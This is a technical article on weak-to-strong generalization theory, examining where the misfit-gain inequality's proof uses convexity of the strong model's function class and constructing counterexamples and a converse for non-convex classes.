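# Does the strong model's function class have to be convex for misfit-based weak-to-strong guarantees?

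## What do misfit-based guarantees claim, and what do they assume?

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model (the student) learns only from the labels of a weaker model (the teacher) and still ends up more accurate than the teacher. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the setup as a stand-in for a problem they expect in the future, when people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Theorists have since looked for conditions that guarantee the student improves on its teacher. One family of results ties the improvement to the *misfit*, the amount by which the trained student still disagrees with the teacher's labels. The first proofs assume that the set of functions available to the student is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear regression on fixed features satisfies this assumption, but most practical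 classifiers and fully fine-tuned networks do not, and it is not obvious how much of the guarantee still holds without it.

### The observation behind the theory

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small language model (the teacher) on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model (the student) on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, and reported how much of the performance gap between the teacher and this copy was closed by the student. The student beat its teacher in almost all the settings they tried. With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap on standard language tasks. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and in reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer) students usually closed only about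 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and teacher gave the same answer. A student that agreed with its teacher on every test input would have the same accuracy, so any improvement has to come from disagreement. After ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students had copied some of the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to copy them. An extra loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying further, and for the smallest teacher and the largest student it raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. Disagreement and improvement therefore rose together, but the experiments do not explain why a student's disagreements should make it more accurate.

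The setup is still in use, and its results are as uneven as the original ones. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 students on unfiltered answers from the family's smallest model, which scored 52.6% on a group of multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, reached 86.0%, but it had already scored 79.4% before training, so beating the teacher was easy in that case. On the harder task of predicting human preferences between chat replies, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand and closed at most 23% of the gap.

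### The framework and the theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) gave the first proof linking the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They treat regression, where a model outputs a real number and the loss is the squared error. Each model in their framework has two parts, a representation and a head. Pretraining fixes the representation, which maps raw inputs to feature vectors. Fine-tuning then chooses only the head, which maps features to an output, from a permitted class such as the linear functions.

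Let *w* be the function that the weak model computes after its own fine-tuning, *g* the true target function, and *s* the function that the student computes after training on *w*'s labels. The strong class *V* is the set of all functions the student could have ended up with, that is, every permitted head composed with the strong representation. The squared distance between two functions *a* and *b* is the mean of their squared difference over the data distribution:

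‖a − b‖² = E[(a(x) − b(x))²]

With this distance, the weak error is ‖w − g‖² and the student error is ‖s − g‖². The misfit is ‖s − w‖², the student's remaining loss on the weak labels after training. The gain is the weak error minus the student error, so it is positive when the student beats the teacher.

Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues has three conditions:

1. The student *s* is the exact minimiser of ‖f − w‖² over all *f* in *V*, with the distance taken over the whole data distribution and not over a sample.
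2. The target *g* lies in *V*. This condition goes by the name of realizability.
3. *V* is convex.

Under these conditions,

‖s − g‖² ≤ ‖w − g‖² − ‖s − w‖²

or, in words, the student error is at most the weak error minus the misfit. Moving the terms around gives the form *gain ≥ misfit*, the misfit-gain inequality. The proof is geometric and treats *s* as the projection of *w* onto *V*, the member of *V* nearest to *w*.

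The theorem places no condition on the teacher *w*. The inequality holds even if the teacher has a poor representation, was trained badly, or makes systematic errors of any kind. This is a large part of the theorem's appeal, since nobody knows in advance what mistakes a weak supervisor will make. The misfit is also easy to estimate from the two models and unlabelled inputs, whereas estimating the gain requires correct labels. Under the three conditions, the misfit is a lower bound on the gain.

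For example, suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are equally likely, the strong representation maps them to 1 and 2, and a head multiplies its input by a slope *c*. A function in *V* then outputs *c* on x₁ and 2*c* on x₂. Let the target be g = (1, 2), which has slope 1, and let the teacher output w = (4, 3), which no slope can produce. The nearest member of *V* has slope 2, so s = (2, 4). If the slope must lie between 0 and 1.5, the nearest member has slope 1.5, so s = (1.5, 3).

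| Quantity | Formula | Any slope | Slope from 0 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak error | ‖w − g‖² | 5 | 5 |
| Misfit | ‖s − w‖² | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| Student error | ‖s − g‖² | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Gain | weak error − student error | 2.5 | 4.375 |

With unrestricted slopes, the gain equals the misfit exactly. The same is true for every teacher when *V* contains *g* and consists of all linear heads on a fixed representation. Charikar and colleagues used linear heads in their main experiments, and in the synthetic ones the measured gain was almost exactly the misfit. When the slope is capped, *V* is still convex but no longer contains every multiple of its members, and the gain exceeds the misfit.

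### Realizability and exact training

Realizability requires that some permitted head on the strong model's features reproduce the target exactly. The target need not be a simple function of the raw input, and Charikar and colleagues allow it to arise from a representation that neither model has. This assumption matches the hope of Burns and colleagues that a weak supervisor only has to elicit what the strong model already knows.

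Without realizability, disagreement can mean that the student is worse than its teacher. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles in their synthetic experiments, so that an eight-layer network taught a two-layer one. The teacher's labels were then nearly correct, and the student could not represent the target well. The misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its teacher.

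Real data satisfy the condition only approximately. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, tested an analogous inequality for classification on language and image datasets and found that misfits were consistently larger than gains. Their strong models had a noticeable test loss even when trained on correct labels, so the targets lay outside the class. The gain followed the misfit much more closely when they measured the weak and strong models' errors against the best strong model they could train instead of the true labels.

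A second theorem of Charikar and colleagues still assumes convexity but allows the target *g* to lie slightly outside *V* and the number of weak labels to be finite. Suppose the best function in *V* lies at squared distance ε from *g*, the student sees only *n* weak labels, and all outputs are bounded. With high probability, the inequality then holds up to error terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4), so the guarantee weakens gradually as the target moves away from *V* or the number of labels falls. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that later results in the family also bound the student error by the weak error minus the misfit plus a residual, and that the papers differ in which assumptions keep the residual small.

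The residual can be large. Charikar and colleagues computed the weak error minus the misfit for eight teachers on ESOL, a dataset of molecular properties. By Theorem 1, this difference is an upper bound on the student error. But the average difference was negative for four of the eight teachers, and a squared error can't be below zero. Charikar and colleagues take this as a sign that the error terms are not negligible on ESOL.

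### What convexity means here

A set of functions is convex if, for any two members *a* and *b* and any weight λ between 0 and 1, the function λa + (1 − λ)b is also a member. Charikar and colleagues assume that the class of heads is convex and show in a few lines that *V* is then convex too.

Linear heads satisfy the definition. If one head multiplies the features by a weight vector *u* and another by *v*, their average multiplies the features by (*u* + *v*)/2, so it is also a linear head. The capped slopes in the example above satisfy it too, because the average of two numbers between 0 and 1.5 is also between 0 and 1.5.

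Adding a sigmoid to a linear head makes the class non-convex. The sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and binary classifiers use it to turn a score into a probability. Take a single feature *z* and all heads of the form σ(az + b). This class includes the constant ½, where *a* and *b* are both zero, and σ(z). The average of these two heads rises from near ¼ to near ¾ as *z* increases. Every head in the class is either constant or ranges from near 0 to near 1, so the average is not in the class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju use a linear map followed by a sigmoid as their example of why the strong class is usually not convex in practice, and Xu and colleagues make the same point about softmax, which extends the sigmoid to more than two labels.

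*V*, the set of functions as they behave on the data, has to be convex, and the formula of the head does not always determine whether it is. If *z* takes only two distinct values, the heads σ(az + b) can produce any pair of outputs strictly between 0 and 1, and those pairs form a convex set. If *z* takes more than two values, the set of outputs is not convex.

The theorem requires *V* to be a convex set. The functions in *V* need not themselves be convex, as Charikar and colleagues note; with a deep network as the representation, they can have any shape. A convex training problem also does not guarantee that *V* is convex. For example, fitting a single sigmoid head with the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex optimisation problem in the head's weights, but the functions those weights produce do not form a convex set.

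### What does not follow from the theorem

The inequality holds for every teacher, but for some teachers both sides are zero. If *w* is in *V*, the member of *V* nearest to *w* is *w* itself, so the student copies the teacher, errors included, and misfit and gain are both zero. In the two-input example, this happens for any teacher of the form (c, 2c), however far its slope is from the correct one. A guarantee of positive gain therefore requires a teacher whose errors the student cannot fully reproduce. Burns and colleagues similarly noted that, in their own experiments, plain fine-tuning on weak labels with unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation and no improvement.

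Training on a finite sample can change this. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a teacher and a student that use the same linear class and the same training rule, least squares with the smallest weights that fit the data. The teacher learns from noisy correct labels, and the student learns from *m* labels produced by the teacher. When *m* is smaller than the number of weights, the student has too little information to reconstruct the teacher, and what it loses may be mostly the teacher's noise. They prove that the student beats the teacher on average exactly when *m* falls in an intermediate range, where there are enough labels to learn the signal but too few to pass on much of the noise. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes that the student is the exact minimiser over the whole distribution. But it shows that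 a student can improve on its teacher for reasons unrelated to misfit or the shape of *V*. Zeinalpour and Najafi list other such reasons from the literature, including early stopping and heavier regularization of the student.

Something similar may have happened in the experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, where the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 52.6% to 59.2% after training on its own answers. Accuracy is not squared error, though, and practice with the answer format could account for part of the rise.

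The bound on the student's error is the weak teacher's error minus the misfit, so a bad teacher can have a large misfit and still produce a bad student. A large misfit alone is therefore not a reason to prefer one teacher over another. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the teacher for which this difference is smallest. On Lipop, another molecular dataset, this rule picked the best of eight students. On FreeSolv, it picked a student with an error of about 5.0, while the best student had an error of 3.8.

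Theorem 1 gives sufficient conditions, so it does not determine what happens when the student's class is not convex. Two questions about such students are easily confused. The first is whether a given non-convex class *V* guarantees that the gain is at least the misfit for every teacher *w* and every target *g* in *V*. A single pair of *w* and *g* that violates the inequality rules out this guarantee, however rare such pairs are in practice. The second is whether a particular student improves, given its own teacher, target and class. A student can improve even if its class has no general guarantee, and an experiment in which students gain is evidence only about cases like those tested.

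## Where does the proof use convexity?

The proof of Theorem 1 uses convexity only to establish an inequality about the student's position relative to its teacher and the target. It combines this inequality with an algebraic identity that holds for any three functions.

### An identity for any three functions

The teacher's error on an input is w − g, which equals (w − s) + (s − g). Squaring this sum and averaging over the data distribution gives

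‖w − g‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2E[(w − s)(s − g)]

The left side is the weak error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student error. Now define the *cross term*

c = E[(w − s)(g − s)]

The last factor is g − s instead of s − g, so the sign flips, and rearranging gives

**gain = misfit − 2c**

This holds however *s* came about and whatever set it belongs to. Two facts follow:

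- The gain is at least the misfit exactly when c ≤ 0.
- The gain is at least zero exactly when c ≤ misfit/2.

If *c* lies between zero and half the misfit, the student still improves on its teacher, but by less than the misfit.

If each function is a point in space, the cross term *c* is the dot product of the arrow from *s* to *w* and the arrow from *s* to *g*. The angle at *s* is wider than 90 degrees when *c* is negative. It is a right angle when *c* is zero, and the identity is then Pythagoras' theorem for the triangle with corners *w*, *s* and *g*. In the earlier two-input example, the uncapped student s = (2, 4) has c = 0, and the capped student s = (1.5, 3) has c = −0.625, so the capped student's gain exceeds its misfit by 1.25.

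### Why convexity keeps the cross term from being positive

Charikar and colleagues show that c ≤ 0 by asking what would happen if the student moved slightly towards the target.

1. The student *s* is the projection of *w* onto *V*, so no member of *V* is closer to *w*.
2. Let s_t = s + t(g − s) be the point a fraction *t* of the way from *s* to *g*. This is the weighted average (1 − t)s + tg. Both *s* and *g* belong to *V*, so convexity puts s_t in *V* as well.
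3. Therefore s_t is no closer to *w* than *s* is. Expanding the square gives ‖w − s_t‖² = ‖w − s‖² − 2tc + t²‖g − s‖², and this must be at least ‖w − s‖².
4. Cancelling ‖w − s‖² and dividing by 2t leaves c ≤ (t/2)‖g − s‖². This holds for every *t* between 0 and 1, however small, so c ≤ 0.

If *c* were positive, a short step towards the target would subtract about 2*tc* from the training loss and add *t*²‖*g* − *s*‖². For small enough *t*, the subtracted term is larger, so *s* would not have been the minimiser. Charikar and colleagues summarise the result by saying that any misfit is "in the correct direction".

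The argument needs small values of t. At t = 1, the point s_t is the target, which is in *V* by realizability alone. The inequality in step 4 then gives only c ≤ ‖g − s‖²/2, and substituting this into the identity gives misfit ≤ weak error. This means that the student fits the weak labels at least as well as the target does, which implies nothing about whether the student is more accurate than its teacher.

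If *V* is a linear subspace, the student can also move directly away from *g*. Repeating the argument with negative *t* gives *c* ≥ 0, so *c* is zero and the gain equals the misfit. This is why unrestricted linear heads gave equality in the earlier example. The capped student could move towards slope 1 but not beyond slope 1.5, so its cross term could be negative.

### One segment is enough

Step 2 uses convexity only to keep the points between *s* and *g* inside *V*, so a weaker property is enough. A set is *star-shaped* about one of its members if it contains the line segment from that member to every other member. If *V* is star-shaped about *g*, Theorem 1 holds for that target and for every teacher, even if *V* is not convex.

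A set is convex exactly when it is star-shaped about every one of its members. So the weaker condition helps when something is known about the target, but an argument of this kind needs full convexity if it has to cover every target in *V*.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely inputs and the student has two features, one with values (1, 0) on those inputs and the other with values (1, 1). The student can use either feature with any coefficient, but not both. If we plot each function as the point (*x*, *y*) given by its outputs on the two inputs, *V* is the union of the lines *y* = 0 and *y* = *x*. This set isn't convex, because the average of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is on neither line. It is star-shaped about the origin, where the lines cross, and about no other member.

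Suppose the teacher is w = (0.9, 0.8). The nearest member of *V* is s = (0.85, 0.85). The table gives the results for two possible targets, using squared distances in the plane. Each squared distance is twice the mean squared difference over the two inputs, so the comparisons are unchanged.

| Quantity | Target (0, 0) | Target (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak error | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Student error | 1.445 | 0.745 |
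| Misfit | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Cross term *c* | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gain | 0.005 | −0.095 |

The teacher, the student and the misfit are the same in both columns. With the target at the origin, the segment from *s* to *g* runs along the line y = x, and the inequality holds with equality. With the target at (1, 0), the student is worse than its teacher. Moving about 7% of the way from *s* towards this target would cut the misfit from 0.005 to about 0.0016, but the resulting function uses both features, so the student can't reach it.

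Part of the guarantee survives if *V* contains some points of the segment but not those closest to *s*. Suppose the point at fraction *t* is in *V*, or is at any rate no closer to *w* than *s* is. Then c ≤ (t/2)‖g − s‖² for that one value of *t*, and the identity gives

student error ≤ (weak error − misfit)/(1 − t)

A point one tenth of the way along loosens the bound by a factor of about 1.11, and the midpoint loosens it by a factor of 2. *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016) uses the same midpoint condition to bound how fast a fitted function approaches the best one in its class.

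### Theorem 2 uses convexity twice

Theorem 2 is the extension mentioned earlier, to a target slightly outside *V* and a finite number *n* of weak labels. Let *v* be the member of *V* nearest to the target, at squared distance ε from it, and let *ŝ* be the student that fits the *n* labels best. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

‖ŝ − g‖² ≤ ‖w − g‖² − ‖ŝ − w‖² + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4))

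where *C* is a constant that measures the complexity of the class of heads.

The proof still refers to *s*, the exact projection of *w* onto *V*, although the student never computes it. Since *v* is in *V*, Theorem 1 applies with *v* as the target, and this is the first step that uses convexity. Charikar and colleagues then replace *v* by *g* with the triangle inequality, ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a − d‖ + ‖d − b‖. Because the theorem uses squared distances, the sum has to be squared, which leaves a product such as 2√(ε × weak error) and gives the √ε term.

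It remains to replace *s* by *ŝ*. A standard argument about random samples shows that the misfit of *ŝ*, measured over the whole distribution, exceeds that of *s* by at most order n^(−1/2). But two functions can be equally far from *w* and still be far from each other, so the proof also has to show that *ŝ* is close to *s*. Charikar and colleagues do this by repeating the argument for Theorem 1 with *ŝ* in the place of the target:

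‖ŝ − s‖² ≤ ‖ŝ − w‖² − ‖s − w‖²

The proof uses convexity a second time to turn a small difference in misfit into a small distance between the two students. The squared distance is of order n^(−1/2), so the distance is of order n^(−1/4), and applying the triangle inequality again carries that rate into the theorem. Mulgund and Pabbaraju take the same second step in their extension to other losses.

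Being star-shaped about *g* does not help here, because the relevant segment runs from *s* to *ŝ*. In the two-line example, a teacher at about (0.924, 0.383) is equally far from both lines. The nearest points are (0.924, 0) on one line and (0.653, 0.653) on the other. Each has a misfit of about 0.15, but the squared distance between them is 0.5. Sampling noise determines which of the two the student learns, and collecting more labels does not bring the two points closer together.

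### The same inequality in learning theory

The inequality in the second step predates weak-to-strong generalization and comes from the study of *agnostic learning*, in which a learner fits labels without assuming that any function in its class produced them. The learner aims to do nearly as well as f\*, the best function in the class. The *excess loss* of another function *f* is its expected loss minus that of f\*.

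For squared loss and a convex class of bounded functions, the squared distance from *f* to f\* is at most the excess loss of *f*. *Local Rademacher complexities* makes an inequality of this form one of its conditions for fast learning. If the labels are the teacher's outputs *w*, then f\* is the student *s*. Choosing *f* to be the target *g* gives

‖g − s‖² ≤ ‖g − w‖² − ‖s − w‖²

which is Theorem 1. Learning theorists had mainly used the inequality to show that any nearly optimal fit is close to the best one. Charikar and colleagues apply it to a function that the student isn't trying to find and that may fit the weak labels badly.

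The inequality also affects how many labels a learner needs, as *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) explains. With n labels, sampling error limits the excess loss *r* of the fitted function to about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between its loss and that of f\*. If σ is treated as a constant, *r* falls like n^(−1/2). But if a small excess loss forces the fitted function to be close to f\*, the two losses are also close on most inputs, and σ² is at most a constant multiple of *r*. Then *r* is at most of order √(r/n), so it is at most of order 1/n. Very rich classes do not generally reach this rate, because the learner has to control the sampling error of many functions at once.

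Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998) showed in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss* that, for a convex class with finite pseudodimension (a measure of the capacity of a set of real-valued functions), reaching an excess loss of η takes on the order of 1/η labels, up to logarithms. For a class whose closure is not convex, they claimed that it takes at least on the order of 1/η². Ignoring constants and logarithms, an excess loss of 0.01 would require 100 labels in the convex case and at least 10,000 in the other.

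*Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* identified a gap in the proof of the second claim but did not settle whether the claim is true. In *Correction to “The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss”* (2008), Lee, Bartlett and Williamson accepted that the proof was wrong and restored the result for finite-dimensional classes. The result also holds for any class whose members, restricted to some finite set of inputs, form a set with a non-convex closure. The corrected proof uses a function with two different nearest members in the class, like the teacher halfway between the two lines. The error does not affect the result for convex classes.

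For a convex *V* with finite pseudodimension, the excess misfit of *ŝ* should be of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors, but Theorem 2 uses the slower rate n^(−1/2). Using the faster rate in the second step would improve the theorem's sample terms from n^(−1/4) to roughly n^(−1/2). The proof would then use convexity for the sample terms as well as for the inequality itself.

Learning rates for non-convex classes are not always slow. *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* gives fast rates for "most" targets, where the target is the average label function. Its bounds depend on how far the target is from functions that have more than one nearest member in the class. In the weak-to-strong setting, the weak labels take the place of this target, so the second step of Theorem 2 should be least reliable when two functions in the strong class are nearly tied as the closest to the weak teacher.

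The shape of *V* also makes no difference when the teacher's labels are a member of the class plus random noise with mean zero, independent of the input. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) points out that the condition for fast rates then holds even in non-convex classes. The student recovers that member of the class. The noise is uncorrelated with every function of the input, so c = 0, and both the gain and the misfit equal the variance of the noise. This is a reasonable model of an annotator who makes random slips. A trained weak model's errors, however, are a function of the input and may be correlated with g − s.

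Lee and colleagues suggested learning the convex hull of a non-convex class, which is the set of all weighted averages of its members. The hull contains the target whenever *V* does, so Theorem 1 applies to a student trained over the hull. But a larger class can reproduce more of the teacher's errors. In the two-line example, the hull is the entire plane, so the student copies *w* exactly, and gain and misfit are both zero.

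Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, study a smaller enlargement. Their learner first finds the best-fitting member of the class, then fits again over all the segments that join this member to the others. For any class, they prove a weaker form of the inequality, with a constant of 1/18 that they did not try to optimise. For a student trained this way on a realizable target, it implies

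student error ≤ 18 × (weak error − misfit)

with all three quantities measured on the training inputs. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is more than 17/18 of the weak error. For the teacher halfway between the two lines, one of the new segments passes through *w*, so this student copies its teacher too.

### What remains without convexity

Suppose *V* is an arbitrary set that contains the target, and the student is still the exact minimiser. The target was one of the functions the student could have chosen, so the misfit is at most the weak error. The triangle inequality then gives

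‖s − g‖ ≤ ‖s − w‖ + ‖w − g‖ ≤ 2‖w − g‖

and squaring both sides gives

**student error ≤ 4 × weak error**

This bound needs realizability but no assumption about the shape of *V*. It limits the damage from training on weak labels but does not guarantee any improvement. A class with two members comes close to the factor of four when the teacher is almost halfway between them.

If the misfit is known, the first half of the inequality gives a sharper bound, (√misfit + √weak error)². The table compares this bound with the one from Theorem 1 when the weak error is 1.

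| Misfit | Student error at most, *V* convex | Student error at most, any *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

With a convex class, the upper bound on the student's error falls as the misfit grows. Without convexity, the bound rises with the misfit, because a student that has moved further from its teacher may also have moved further from the target. The two bounds are equal only when the student copies its teacher.

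The factor-four bound also extends to imperfect training. If the student's misfit exceeds the smallest possible value by η, its error is at most (√(weak error) + √(weak error + η))². This doesn't require a second use of convexity, because the proof uses the student's distance from its teacher directly, without showing that the student is close to *s*. If the target lies outside *V* at squared distance ε, the exact minimiser's distance from the target is at most 2√(weak error) + √ε.

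## Can a large disagreement bring no gain when the class is not convex?

Yes, a student can meet every condition of Theorem 1 except convexity, disagree strongly with its teacher, and be no more accurate than the teacher or much less accurate. Charikar and colleagues say only that their theorems "notably do not apply" to non-convex classes, and they give no example in which the inequality fails. The three constructions below are simple enough to check by hand. In each, the target *g* belongs to *V* and the student *s* is the exact minimiser over the whole data distribution, so only the missing convexity can explain the failure.

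### Two functions

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs and *V* contains only two functions, with outputs (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2). The target is g = (1, 0), and the teacher outputs w = (0, 0). In the plane, the teacher and the two members of *V* are the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the squared distance between any two of them, averaged over the inputs, is 1/2.

If the student is s = (1/2, √3/2), the weak error, the misfit and the student error are all 1/2, so the gain is zero. This misfit is the largest that realizability allows, and in a convex class it would imply zero student error.

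The target and *s* fit the weak labels equally well here, so minimising the misfit exactly could also have returned the target. Shifting the teacher slightly towards *s* breaks the tie. If the teacher outputs one tenth of *s*, about (0.05, 0.087), then *s* is the only minimiser. The weak error is now 0.455, the misfit is 0.405 and the student error is still 0.5, so the student is slightly worse than its teacher.

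### Two constants

The harm can be much larger. Let *V* contain only the constant functions 0 and 1.99, let the target be 0, and let the teacher output 1 on every input. The teacher is 0.99 away from 1.99 and 1 away from 0, so the student is s = 1.99. The weak error is 1, the misfit is 0.9801 and the student error is 3.9601, so the gain is −2.9601. The student error is almost four times the weak error, which is the limit derived earlier, and increasing 1.99 toward 2 brings it arbitrarily close to that limit.

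If the target is 1.99 instead, with the same teacher and class, the student is still the same function and the misfit is still 0.9801, but the student now has no error and the gain equals the misfit. Without convexity, the same misfit can therefore occur with a perfect student or with one whose error is almost four times its teacher's, and only correct labels can distinguish the two cases.

A similar ambiguity exists for convex classes when the target lies outside the class. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes a student whose misfit is 1 and whose gain is 3 for one target and −1 for another, and proves that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two cases.

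### A smooth class

Few practical models have only two possible outputs. The next class has no gaps between its functions, so gaps can't be the cause if the same trouble occurs there. Let *x* be uniform from 0 to 2π, and let *V* contain the functions cos(x + θ) for every phase θ. A linear head on the two features cos *x* and sin *x* produces exactly this class if its weight vector must have length one.

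The target is g = cos *x*, and the teacher is w = 0.1·cos(x + θ₀), where cos θ₀ = 0.55, so the teacher's phase is off by about 57 degrees and its amplitude is a tenth of the target's. The member of *V* nearest to w is s = cos(x + θ₀), so training corrects the amplitude but keeps the wrong phase. The weak error and the student error are both 0.45, so the gain is zero even though the misfit is 0.405.

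The minimiser in this example is unique, and the training loss has no other local minimum in θ, so the result doesn't depend on an optimiser getting stuck. The gain is zero because a wrong phase adds little error at a low amplitude, where the output is close to zero everywhere, and much more at full amplitude. At a phase error of 57 degrees, the extra error cancels the benefit of correcting the amplitude.

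More generally, a teacher r·cos(x + θ₀) with an amplitude *r* between 0 and 1 has

gain = ½(1 − r)(2cos θ₀ − 1 − r)

while the misfit is ½(1 − r)², whatever the phase. The table gives the results for r = 0.1.

| Phase error | Weak error | Misfit | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 20° | 0.411 | 0.405 | 0.060 | 0.351 |
| 57° | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0 |
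| 90° | 0.505 | 0.405 | 1 | −0.495 |
| 180° | 0.605 | 0.405 | 2 | −1.395 |

The student's gain reaches the misfit only when the phase is exactly right. If the phase is off by less than about 57 degrees, the student still improves on its teacher, but by less than the misfit. Beyond that, it does worse than its teacher.

### Replacing each class by its convex hull

Theorem 1 does apply to a student that can choose any function in the convex hull of *V*. The next table compares this student with the one limited to *V* using the original teachers and targets.

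| Class | Misfit in *V* | Gain in *V* | Misfit in hull | Gain in hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two constants | 0.9801 | −2.9601 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosines | 0.405 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The convex hull of the two functions is the line segment between them. The point on it nearest to the teacher is the midpoint, (0.75, 0.433), where the student's error is 1/8. The gain is 3/8, the same as the misfit.

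For the two constants, the convex hull contains every constant from 0 to 1.99, including the teacher's output of 1. For the cosines, it contains every cosine with an amplitude of at most one, which the linear head produces if its weight vector may have length below one. The hull contains the teacher in both cases, so the student copies the teacher, which avoids the harm but brings no gain.

Using the hull also loses improvements that the smaller class would have made. If the target is 1.99, the student limited to two constants has no error, while the hull student keeps the teacher's error of 0.9801. For the cosine teacher with a phase error of 20 degrees, the gain falls from 0.351 to zero. Enlarging the class therefore protects against bad outcomes, but it sacrifices a lot of improvement when the original restrictions on the class were correct and useful. Mulgund and Pabbaraju nevertheless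 base a training method for classifiers on this idea, approximating the hull with averages of *k* heads.

### Every non-convex class has a harmful case

These examples are not special. Suppose that every teacher has a nearest member of *V*, so that the student always exists. Then the following converse of Theorem 1 holds:

**If the student is never worse than its teacher, for every teacher *w* and every target *g* in *V*, then *V* is convex.**

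The proof uses the identity gain = misfit − 2c, where *c* is the cross term E[(w − s)(g − s)].

1. Suppose that *c* is positive for some teacher *w* and target *g*.
2. Replace the teacher by w_t = s + t(w − s), which lies a fraction *t* of the way from *s* to *w*. The student does not change. If some member of *V* were closer to w_t than *s* is, the triangle inequality would make it closer to *w* as well.
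3. Moving the teacher multiplies the misfit by t² but the cross term only by *t*. The new gain is t²·misfit − 2tc, which is negative for any positive *t* below 2c/misfit. This contradicts the assumption that the student is never worse, so *c* cannot be positive for any teacher and target.
4. For a teacher outside *V*, c ≤ 0 means that every member of *V* lies in one half-space. Its boundary passes through *s* at a right angle to the line from *s* to *w*, and the teacher is on the other side. Each teacher outside *V* gives such a half-space, which contains *V* and excludes that teacher. *V* is therefore the intersection of all these half-spaces. Half-spaces are convex, and an intersection of convex sets is convex.

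Together with Theorem 1, this means that a non-convex class loses both the guaranteed size of the gain and the guarantee that, for every teacher and target, the student is no worse than its teacher. This is because, for exact minimisers, any class with the second guarantee also satisfies the full misfit-gain inequality.

The cosines show how the proof turns a reduced gain into a loss. A teacher with an amplitude of 0.1 and a phase error of 20 degrees has an error of 0.411, and its student has an error of 0.0603. Raising the teacher's amplitude to 0.91 without changing its phase lowers its error to 0.0589. The student does not change, so its error is now higher than the teacher's.

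The converse has a published counterpart in optimisation theory. Kolobov, Reich and Zalas (2017), in *Weak, Strong and Linear Convergence of a Double-Layer Fixed Point Algorithm*, call an operator *quasi-nonexpansive* if it never moves a point further from any of the operator's fixed points, which are the points it leaves unchanged. If the operator is training on weak labels, its fixed points are the members of *V*, because the student copies any teacher already in the class. Being quasi-nonexpansive means that the student is never worse than its teacher. The paper cites an earlier result that the fixed points of a quasi-nonexpansive operator always form a closed convex set.

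The same literature calls operators that satisfy the misfit-gain inequality *cutters*. *On the finite convergence of a projected cutter method* (2014) defines them by an inequality that matches Theorem 1 term by term. *Extrapolation and Local Acceleration of an Iterative Process for Common Fixed Point* (2012) explains that they are called cutters because the boundary of the half-space cuts the starting point off from the fixed points. It also shows that the set of fixed points is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces, as in step 4.

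### Other training rules do not help

The result about quasi-nonexpansive operators does not require the operator to find a nearest point, so the converse also covers students that minimise a different loss or stop training early, as long as the weak labels determine a student in *V*. A second proof shows this directly and also quantifies the harm.

Let the teacher be a weighted average of some members v₁, …, v_k of *V*, with weights λ₁, …, λ_k. For any function *s*,

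Σ λᵢ‖s − vᵢ‖² = Σ λᵢ‖w − vᵢ‖² + ‖s − w‖²

The cross terms cancel because the weighted average of the differences w − vᵢ is zero. If each vᵢ is a possible target, the left side is the student error averaged over these targets, and the first sum on the right is the weak error averaged in the same way. So the average gain equals minus the misfit.

In the class with two constants, the teacher's output of 1 is a weighted average of 1.99 and 0, with weights of about 0.5025 and 0.4975. The gain is 0.9801 if the target is 1.99 and −2.9601 if the target is 0. With the same weights, the average gain is −0.9801.

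If *V* is not convex, some weighted average of its members lies outside *V*. Suppose the teacher is that average and the target is one of the averaged members. Any student in *V* then has a positive misfit with the teacher, so it must be worse than the teacher for at least one of these targets. A different loss or a penalty on large weights can change which target that is, but the student will still be worse for at least one.

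This describes a teacher that outputs the weighted average of several plausible targets, which already minimises its expected squared error. A student that must choose one member of *V* increases that error by the misfit, unless training also provides information about which target is correct.

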